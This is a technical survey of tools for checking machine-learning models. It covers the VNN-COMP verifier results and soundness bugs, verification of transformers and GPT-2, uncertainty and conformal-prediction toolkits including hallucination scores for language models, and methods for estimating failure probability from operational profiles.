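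VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In 2026 there were 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result.

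α,β-CROWN won, as it solved 3,164 instances (93.8%), of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92.1%, PyRAT 79.4% and NeuralSAT 78.2%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46.0% on a machine with no GPU. Much of what the leaders add therefore lies in splitting, tighter bounds and faster hardware.

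The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| safeNLP | classifies sentences already converted to 30 numbers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| cersyve | certifies that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 12 |
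| CIFAR-100 | classifies small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | classifies road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Vision transformer | classifies small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | classifies large photographs | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGGNet16 instance, partly because some of the properties let only one or a few pixels change. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which round their weights to +1 or −1.

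The overall figure of 93.8% depends heavily on which instances the organisers included. Almost a third came from safeNLP, which uses very small networks. The CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks were harder because their creators removed instances that a basic verifier could already prove. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and most teams tuned their tools. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the success rate a company would get on its own network.

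### Errors in the verifiers

Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong results or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 penalties, many of which its developer attributes to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA one each. PyRAT had none, and neither did Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

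Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but the network rounds numbers when it runs, so its output near a decision boundary can differ slightly from the output in the proof. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample if it works and otherwise accept the proof, so a false proof can earn full points if nobody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported proofs for 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools because its builders removed most instances in which an attack succeeded. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and its vision transformer result could be either a real advance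 or a bug.

Two benchmarks address this problem. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, and SAT ReLU uses logic puzzles whose answers are known in advance. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Neural controllers

A proof about a single output is not enough for a controller. CORA and NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can analyse the controller together with a mathematical model of the machine it steers. They start from a set of possible states, bound the controller's actions, use the model to bound the next states, and repeat. CORA's developers give the example of a car that must keep a safe distance over a period of time. Any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step, which makes long periods difficult to analyse.

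The cersyve benchmark combines a controller and a model of the machine it controls with a safety certificate, a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state meets the safety constraints, and that a machine in a marked state always moves to a marked state. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. These proofs cover the entire range of states, but the systems have only two to six state variables.

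In another benchmark, tools try to prove that a drone's controller is stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool proved any. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate the real dynamics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only if the network imitates them accurately enough.

### Tree ensembles

VNN-COMP accepts only neural networks, but verifiers also exist for tree ensembles, such as VoTE (Linköping University) and Veritas (KU Leuven). Each tree divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives one fixed output per box, so the verifier has no curves to approximate. Verification is still difficult because boxes from different trees can combine in many ways.

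As with the small network above, bounding each tree separately gives a range that is too wide. Suppose one tree adds 1 to a loan applicant's score if their income is above 50,000, and another adds 1 if it is below 30,000. The separate maxima add up to 2, but no applicant can score more than 1. A verifier has to rule out such impossible combinations, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

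### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models, have a step called attention, which multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. A flat surface is a poor bound for a product. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, one valid upper bound on qk is q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1 this gives 3, although the product is −1. A second bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but equally poor at q = −1 and k = 1.

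Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express the lower of these two bounds with a ReLU to reuse methods developed for ordinary networks. On 1,400 tasks with ten small models that classify text as positive or negative, their method gave tighter results than the previous best on most tasks, but took longer. They still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly.

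For language models, researchers have so far verified only parts of a model, or its behavior under very small changes to its input. Most of this work uses GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used CORA to bound, one layer at a time, the difference between a part of GPT-2 and a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it. These bounds do not prove a property of GPT-2's answers. Covering the whole model would require the outputs proved for each layer to fall within the inputs assumed for the next, but for one of the middle layers, the assumed set was about five times too small.

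In the same study, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. In those cases, the robustness property is false, so no verifier could prove it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover all of GPT-2 at once. They slightly alter the numbers that represent each word and check that the predicted next word stays the same. They certified 98%, 92% and 40% of the 50 prompts tested at each of three sizes of change, taking about 22 seconds per prompt. By their calibration on a smaller model, the two larger changes are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word.

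These results are described as sound, but part of the bound is an estimate from 20 random samples, multiplied by 2 for safety. With an earlier multiplier of 1.5, the method certified two cases that an attack then broke. No attack has broken a certificate since the change, but the results are strong test evidence, not proofs. A fully proved bound exists, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

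*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies only one small mechanism, which closes quotation marks, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, after changes that make the model easier to check. None of this work provides a tool that could prove that a current language model never gives a certain kind of answer.

Proving a property of a model is hopeless without access to its weights, though access alone would not be enough. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound black-box verifier may have to try every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and word fragments), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens.

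### The main verifiers compared

The table leaves out SuperSimple and Agate, which are a baseline and an early prototype. "Demonstrated" means that the VNN-COMP organisers ran the tool in 2026 and it solved instances of that kind.

| Tool | Model access | Training data | Model types | Input types | Tasks | Run-time support | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | white box | not required | neural networks, including small transformers | images, tables, time series, text as numbers | classification, regression, object detection, control | none | demonstrated |
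| Vibecheck | white box | not required | neural networks, including small transformers | images, tables, time series, text as numbers | classification, regression, object detection, control | none | demonstrated |
| PyRAT | white box | not required | neural networks, including small transformers | images, tables, time series, text as numbers | classification, regression, object detection, control | none | demonstrated |
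| NeuralSAT | white box | not required | neural networks, including small transformers | images, tables, time series, text as numbers | classification, regression, object detection, control | none | demonstrated, with 94 penalties |
| NNV | white box | not required | neural networks, including recurrent and graph networks | images, tables, time series, text as numbers; also video and graphs | classification, regression, control | none | demonstrated; documented for recurrent networks, graphs and video |
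| CORA | white box | not required | neural networks | images, tables, time series, text as numbers | classification, regression, control | none | demonstrated; documented for control over time |
| n2v | white box | not required | neural networks, including small transformers | images, tables, time series, text as numbers | classification, regression, control | none | demonstrated |
| Bright | white box | not required | ReLU networks | images, tables, text as numbers | classification, regression | none | demonstrated |
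| nnenum | white box | not required | ReLU networks | images, tables, time series, text as numbers | classification, regression | none | demonstrated, with 58 penalties |
| ACT | white box | not required | neural networks | images, tables, text as numbers | classification, control | none | demonstrated, with 10 penalties |
| SobolBox | black box | not required | neural networks | tables, time series, text as numbers | classification, regression, control | none | demonstrated for counterexamples; its proofs are unsound |
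| Marabou | white box | not required | neural networks | images, tables | classification, regression, control | none | documented; not in the 2026 competition |
| VoTE | white box | not required | tree ensembles | tables | classification, regression | none | documented |
| Veritas | white box | not required | tree ensembles | tables | classification, regression | none | documented |

NNV supports the widest range of network types. According to *NNV3* (2026), the latest version adds support for graph networks and video classifiers, as well as a probabilistic mode for larger networks that gives statistical guarantees instead of proofs. Unlike the other tools, SobolBox doesn't need access to a network's internals. It samples inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs. Its counterexamples are as good as any other tool's, but its developer acknowledges that it is not sound when it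 reports a property as proved.

Cost and licensing also limit who can use these tools. NNV and CORA need MATLAB, a commercial product, and for some problems α,β-CROWN needs a licence for the optimiser Gurobi. PyRAT is closed source but has a free licence for academic research.

### What a proof covers

The main objection to these tools is that a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that learned models lack the specifications that make very high reliability possible in ordinary software. They conclude that existing methods cannot give provable guarantees for safety-critical systems that use these models, and propose statistical guarantees instead. They also object that verifiers can handle only small networks or changes to a few input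 values. This objection is weaker now, given the results that cover networks with millions of parameters and allow every pixel to change.

Most properties specified for image models cover only tiny regions around individual test images. In one VNN-COMP benchmark on camera movement, the organisers give a typical shift as a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances, but a robot's camera moves much further than this in normal use. Proofs for the regions around 1,000 photographs also do not show how the model will behave on a new photograph.

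Verifier developers reply that properties need not be local. The cersyve proofs cover every state within the stated limits. A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins includes rules that require a part's predicted remaining life to fall within a given range when the sensor readings are within a given range. For image models, some benchmarks put an image generator in front of the classifier so that the inputs include realistic distortions such as slanting. Proofs on these benchmarks depend on how faithfully the generator reproduces the distortions.

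VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the language used to write VNN-COMP properties, also allows a property to compare two runs of the same network. An engineer can now require that an output never falls when a certain input rises, for any pair of inputs in a large region. In a new benchmark of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* similarly extends robustness from the area around test inputs to pairs of inputs in general.

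This reply is convincing for aircraft positions, sensor readings and controller states, because engineers can express their requirements for these in numbers. Pedestrian detectors have no such specification, so proofs about them still have to start from photographs that a person has labelled.

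## Toolkits that measure a model's uncertainty

Uncertainty toolkits work on new inputs, which proofs about labelled photographs do not cover. They give each prediction a number that estimates how likely it is to be wrong. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a wrong answer given with 95% confidence may go unquestioned, while high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts. The machine can also respond itself, as in the example Pintz, Sicking and colleagues give in *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022) of a self-driving car that switches to more cautious driving when it recognises abnormal sensor input.

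Suppose a person checks the predictions a model makes with low confidence. If the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, 45 of them with low confidence, five get through. A model that makes only 30 errors, all with high confidence, would let 30 through.

### Calibration

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and the highest one serves as its confidence. The classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) write in *Torch-Uncertainty* that deep neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

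The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts N labelled predictions into bins by confidence, then compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin b, which holds n_b predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

An invented example with 100 predictions and two bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
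|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 80% | 60 | 95% | 51 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 80% or below | 40 | 70% | 30 | 75% | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With a single bin, average confidence is 85% and accuracy is 81%. The ECE falls to 0.04 because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other. A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence scores help identify errors. A model that is right 81% of the time and gives every prediction 81% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its scores are the same for right and wrong predictions.

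Testers therefore also check how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. They can discard the least confident predictions and measure the error rate on the rest, or compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

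### Ensembles and Bayesian layers: access to training or weights

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. This requires the training data and several times the computation of training one network. Bayesian layers replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution, so each run of the network uses slightly different weights. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Many developers train networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and this method leaves dropout on after training and runs each input several times. It requires the weights but no new training.

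Several predictions for one input also show how much the networks disagree. Toolkits often measure this with entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the separate predictions

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

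Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If two networks both give "pedestrian" a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But neither network is uncertain on its own, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. More training data might settle their disagreement.

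Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this split is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it uses. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested the split by using uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty on two tabular datasets and one dataset of small photographs, even though epistemic uncertainty ought to be the better guide because it shows where more data would help.

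Lafage and colleagues trained a 1,000-class image classifier three times to measure what an ensemble adds. They tested a single network, the ensemble of three, and test-time augmentation, which averages a network's predictions over altered copies of the input.

| Method | Error rate on all images | Error rate on the most confident 80% | Share of images it can answer with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
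| Single network | 19.3% | 9.8% | 64.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 17.8% | 8.5% | 67.6% |
| Test-time augmentation | 24.9% | 25.4% | not reported |

Most of the benefit came from the single network's own confidence. Discarding the fifth of the images it was least confident about halved the error rate. The ensemble improved on this by about one percentage point but needed three times the computation. With test-time augmentation, discarding the least confident fifth did not help. Hofman and colleagues also found a single network hard to beat on this kind of task, although a deep ensemble was clearly better at recognising images very unlike the training data.

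A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. In a test by Lafage and colleagues on synthetic driving scenes, an ensemble of four networks labelled pixels more accurately than a single network but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), 1.58% against 0.51%. They attribute the higher error to the altered images used in training.

### Temperature scaling: access to scores

Temperature scaling corrects a finished model's confidence with a single number, T, the temperature:

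new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 88% becomes 73%. The tester chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

The method needs grey-box access and works with any classifier whose interface returns all the class probabilities. It adjusts only one number, T, so it can correct only a general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. If a model is overconfident in fog and underconfident in sunshine, no value of T fixes both, and a value that works for summer photographs may not work for winter ones.

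### Conformal prediction: access to outputs and a calibration set

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence. The tester picks an error target α, and the method guarantees that the set C(X) for a new input X contains the correct answer Y with at least the remaining probability. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TorchCP*, give the guarantee as:

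P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. Take 99 examples and an error target of 10%. For each example, the tester computes a score that is high when the correct answer fits the model's output badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct class. The tester then sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, rounding up where necessary:

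k = (n + 1)(1 − α) = (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

For a new input, the set includes every class whose score is no higher than this 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, any class with a probability of at least 30% goes into the set. An output of 55% pedestrian, 35% cyclist and 10% post gives the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and an output of 97% pedestrian gives {pedestrian} alone.

The guarantee follows from counting. Together with the new example's score there are 100 scores, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being among the 90 smallest is 90 in 100. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a bad model produces larger, less useful sets.

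For regression, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the true value, so the method needs only black-box access. A bank that uses a vendor's model could apply it using its own records. Stricter targets need more data. A 1% error target requires at least 99 examples, and with exactly 99, the threshold is the largest score. The guarantee holds on average across possible calibration sets. With 99 examples and a 10% error target, the true coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer) typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

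The counting argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every possible order of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. This holds if they all come independently from the same source. It fails when conditions change, as another invented example shows. Suppose 10% of the calibration photographs are foggy, and the sets contain the correct answer for 94% of clear photographs and 54% of foggy ones:

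0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%

In winter, half the photographs are foggy:

0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 54% = 74%

The error rate has risen from 10% to 26%, but the toolkit still labels its output as 90% sets. Even before winter, the guarantee covered only the average over all inputs, so it did not apply to foggy photographs as a group.

Hofman and colleagues measured this second problem on microscope images of mouse bone. Several experts had labelled each image, so the researchers could estimate how probable each label was. With the score described above, the sets contained the correct answer 90.0% of the time overall, but the labels in the set had a combined probability of at least 90% for only 74% of the images. A different score raised the 74% figure to 79%, but the average set grew from 1.46 to 1.82 labels out of a possible three.

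TorchCP includes methods for data that changes after calibration. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, which requires an estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed. Adaptive conformal inference enlarges the prediction sets after an error and shrinks them after a correct result, so it works only if the true answers arrive soon enough. Neither method helps a team that has no labels for the new data and doesn't know how the inputs have changed.

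### Scores for language models

Language models need different scores because they can give an unlimited number of answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model produces a new probability distribution for every token, so there is no single list of class probabilities. The paper also cites evidence that uncertain models tend to give a plausible false answer, called a hallucination, instead of declining to answer.

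UQLM, a toolkit from the US health company CVS Health (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), gives each response a confidence score from 0 to 1. Its black-box scorers put the same question to the model several times and measure how well the answers agree. Other scorers use token probabilities. The paper calls these "white-box", but they don't need access to the model's weights, so this report classes them as grey-box. UQLM can also ask another language model to judge the answer, or combine several scores in a weighted average.

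One measure of agreement, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and then computes the entropy across the groups. If seven of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital and three name Sydney, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten name Canberra, even in different words, it is 0. Every agreement score misses an error that the model repeats in every answer, because ten identical wrong answers score the same as ten identical right ones.

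Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, compared combinations of uncertainty scores that require different levels of access to a model. They collected four models' answers to questions on mathematics, general facts and reading, along with code and longer texts, and trained small classifiers to combine up to 17 scores into one. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 tests, and gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. Combinations of black-box scores, which don't use token probabilities, did nearly as well as combinations of all the scores, while combinations that used only the token probabilities of one answer helped little. A team without access to token probabilities can therefore do nearly as well if it can generate ten extra answers per question, the number used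 in the study.

The scores worked less well on long texts. For GPT-4o, the best AUROC was 0.88 on code but 0.71 on individual factual claims about rivers. All the researchers work at CVS Health. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are well behind today's best, so the figures may not apply to newer models.

### Published comparisons of toolkits

Four papers compare toolkits in tables. The developers of one of the compared toolkits drew up each table.

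| Paper by | Toolkits compared | Basis of comparison | Tasks and data types covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lafage and colleagues | Torch-Uncertainty, Lightning-UQ-Box, BLiTZ, GPyTorch, TorchCP, Bayesian-Torch | methods, metrics and built-in datasets | metrics for classification, regression and segmentation (labelling every pixel); datasets of images and tables |
| Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *UncertaintyZoo* | UncertaintyZoo, UQLM, an earlier set of scorers by UQLM's developers, LUQ | number and categories of methods | task types for UncertaintyZoo's own methods only |
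| Hofman and colleagues | probly, Torch-Uncertainty, Lightning-UQ-Box, untangle | methods | none |
| Huang and colleagues | TorchCP, MAPIE, PUNCC, crepes, Fortuna, TorchUQ, nonconformist | model types, functions and underlying software | classification and regression; graph and language models |

Each paper's own toolkit comes out ahead in its comparison table, partly because the toolkit's developers chose what to compare. TorchCP has a tick in every column of its table. *Torch-Uncertainty* lists 26 metrics for its own library and nine for Lightning-UQ-Box. The main table in *probly* includes only methods that probly has, so no other toolkit could beat it on any row, but its developers also publish a list of 26 methods that other toolkits have and probly lacks.

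The tables also disagree on whether Torch-Uncertainty includes test-time augmentation and a sampling method called SGLD. Lafage and colleagues list both as features, while Hofman and colleagues mark both as missing. The *Torch-Uncertainty* paper reports results for test-time augmentation, so the table in *probly* is likely wrong about that feature, unless a later version of Torch-Uncertainty dropped it.

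Comparing toolkits by their number of methods can also mislead. UncertaintyZoo offers 29 methods, compared with 12 for UQLM in the table by Wu and colleagues, which omits LM-Polygraph, an established toolkit for language models. Some of the 29 give the same information. For example, when there are only two classes, the highest probability and the margin between the top two probabilities rank predictions identically. In the paper's test on vulnerable code, both had a correlation of 0.106 in absolute value with whether the prediction was correct.

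The same test shows why it matters whether a score needs the correct label. On CodeBERT, a model for program code, the average probability score had an absolute correlation of 0.953. Wu and colleagues conclude that scores based on token probabilities work best on such models. But their definitions of average probability, average negative log-likelihood and perplexity all require the correct label, which nobody has when the model is in use. A fourth strong score matches average probability to three decimal places, so it may use the label too. None of the other scores had an absolute correlation above 0.13.

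### What has changed since 2022

The survey by Pintz and colleagues is older, but they had not built any of the toolkits they compared. They searched 180 GitHub projects and found 11 that qualified. Five were general libraries for building probabilistic models, including Pyro and TensorFlow Probability, and four of the 11 could not evaluate the uncertainty estimates they produced. Only IBM's Uncertainty Quantification 360 (UQ360) could add uncertainty estimates to an already trained network, and it was mostly limited to tabular data.

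The survey's tables do not include conformal prediction or language models, but both now have their own toolkits. Methods that work on an already trained model have become common, and Torch-Uncertainty has built-in metrics and test datasets. Among other things, the survey called for uncertainty estimates inside object detectors. None of the four later comparisons has a category for object detection or reinforcement-learning policies, though PUNCC, a conformal library, documents support for object detection.

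### The main toolkits compared

In the training data column, "held-out examples" means labelled examples that the model did not train on.

| Tool | Model access | Training data | Model types | Input types | Tasks | Run-time support | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torch-Uncertainty | white box; grey box for temperature scaling | required for ensembles and Bayesian layers; otherwise held-out examples | neural networks | images, tables, time series, text | classification, regression, segmentation | single inputs | demonstrated by its developers |
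| Lightning-UQ-Box | mainly white box | required for most methods | neural networks | images, tables | classification, regression, segmentation | single inputs | documented |
| probly | white box; grey or black box for some methods | required for many methods; otherwise held-out examples | neural networks, tree ensembles, language models | images, tables, graphs, text | classification, regression, text generation | single inputs | demonstrated by its developers; documented for regression |
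| UQ360 | mainly white box | required for most methods | neural networks | tables | classification, regression | single inputs | documented |
| Uncertainty Toolbox | grey box: predicted values and their spread | held-out examples | any | any | regression | single inputs, after recalibration | documented |
| GluonTS | white box: trains its own models | required | neural networks | time series | regression (forecasting) | single inputs | documented |
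| TorchCP | black or grey box; white box for its training methods | held-out examples | neural networks, language models; some tree ensembles | images, tables, graphs, text | classification, regression, text generation | single inputs | demonstrated by its developers; documented for tree ensembles |
| MAPIE, crepes | black box for regression, grey box for classification | held-out examples | any | any | classification, regression | single inputs | documented |
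| PUNCC | black or grey box | held-out examples | any | any | classification, regression, object detection | single inputs | documented |
| UQLM | black box; grey box for some scores | not required; labelled answers to tune a combined score | language models | text | text generation | single inputs | demonstrated by its developers |
| LM-Polygraph | black, grey or white box, depending on the score | required for a few scores | language models | text | text generation | single inputs | documented |
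| UncertaintyZoo | black, grey or white box, depending on the score | not required | language models | text, including code | classification, text generation | single inputs, except for scores that use labels | demonstrated by its developers on one classification task |

Unlike the robustness libraries and the verifiers, nearly all of these toolkits have run-time support. This support covers the scores they attach to predictions, but not the metrics used to judge the quality of those scores.

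| Score or metric | Available for each prediction in use? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, margin, entropy | yes | class or token probabilities |
| Disagreement within an ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | yes | several networks, or several runs of one |
| Size of a conformal set | yes | a threshold calculated beforehand |
| Agreement between repeated answers | yes | extra answers from the model |
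| Score from a judge model | yes | a second call to a language model |
| ECE, AUROC, coverage, error rate after discarding predictions | no | labels for many predictions |
| Average probability and perplexity as UncertaintyZoo defines them | no | the correct answer |

A team can therefore calculate uncertainty for every prediction a deployed model makes, but it has to label a fresh sample to check whether the scores are still calibrated. The team must also decide how much uncertainty is too much. Monitors such as SPROUT, which reject doubtful predictions, have that decision built in.

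## Tools that estimate how often a model will fail

An uncertainty score applies to a single prediction, but someone approving a system usually needs a figure for a whole period of use, such as the chance that a pedestrian detector processes its next 1,000 scenes without an error. Engineers have estimated such figures for ordinary software for decades, and several research groups have adapted their methods to machine learning. Most of the code these groups have published was written for the experiments in one paper, so there are more methods than tools. The main exception is software that tests how well a model works when the hardware it runs on has faults.

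### From test accuracy to a failure probability

Test accuracy gives every test input the same weight, but users meet some inputs far more often than others. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. A tester divides the possible inputs into regions, then estimates the share of real inputs that fall in each region, OPᵢ, and the model's failure rate there, λᵢ. The overall failure probability is:

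p = Σ OPᵢ × λᵢ

In an invented example, a pedestrian detector works in three kinds of conditions:

| Conditions | Share of scenes in use | Failure rate | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Rain or dusk | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Fog | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0082 |

A test set with equal numbers of scenes from each region would give a failure rate of 0.037, four and a half times too high, while one with only clear scenes would give 0.001, far too low. The chance of getting through 100 independent scenes without a failure is 0.9918¹⁰⁰, or about 44%. Fog accounts for 5% of the scenes but 61% of the failures, so the developers should start with fog.

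The same detector would do much worse in a foggy valley, where shares of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 would raise p to 0.033. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues on these grounds that the same model can be more reliable for one user than for another.

Zhao also separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures will occur. He cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. For the same reason, the number of errors that an attack from a robustness library can cause does not measure how often the model will fail in use.

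A tester can still estimate the failure rate from tests that concentrate on difficult inputs, provided they know how often those inputs occur in use. With the detector above, a tester could run a third of the tests in each region and then apply the weights. The estimate would be about as precise as one from twice as many tests chosen at random from the profile.

In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) used weights in this way to predict how a reinforcement-learning policy would perform in new conditions. The policy moved a simulated robot towards a goal while an obstacle crossed its path. They ran 100,000 tests that covered all obstacle speeds, start times and goal positions evenly, and divided the ranges of these three variables into 1,000 regions. The policy succeeded in 90.35% of tests, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle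 in 5.47%. By reweighting the regions, they predicted all three rates for four new sets of conditions to within two percentage points.

Three variables fully described each scene, and dividing each variable into ten ranges gave 1,000 regions. The method needs at least one test in each region, and ten variables divided the same way would give ten billion regions. Images are harder still, because no short list of variables describes everything that affects the result. The paper doesn't link to any code.

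### How many tests a claim needs

Very reliable models cause a different problem, because a tester may see no failures at all. If a model's failure probability is p, it passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs enough tests that a model at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

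(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 tests without a failure are therefore needed. For small p, the number needed is close to 3 ÷ p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

Such a test is hard to pass, even for a good model. A model that fails once in 20,000 inputs, half the allowed rate, would pass all 29,956 tests only 22% of the time. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 47,400 tests. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) mentions aviation requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

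The calculation assumes that the model stays the same and that the tests are independent draws from the operational profile. Thirty thousand consecutive video frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene.

### Wrong profiles and missing labels

Teams rarely know the operational profile exactly. If the developers of the pedestrian detector took their weights from a log of 100 scenes, five of them foggy, the true share of fog could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. That range puts p between about 0.005 and 0.014, even if the three failure rates are exactly right. Conditions can also change after the log ends. If fog rises to 15% in winter, replacing clear daylight, p more than doubles to 0.018.

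One response is to report a range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns systems of several language models working together, estimates the profile from a usage log. It does not assume a single prior belief about usage, because one is hard to defend when the log is short. Often there is no log. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely record how much people used the system, so nobody can turn the number of incidents into a rate.

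Labels are the other weak point. At one minute each, 30,000 labels take 500 hours, and the labelling error rate has to be lower than the failure rate being claimed. If labellers wrongly mark one correct output in 1,000 as a failure, a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests. If they miss a fifth of real failures, 30,000 tests without a recorded failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 8,000, instead of 1 in 10,000.

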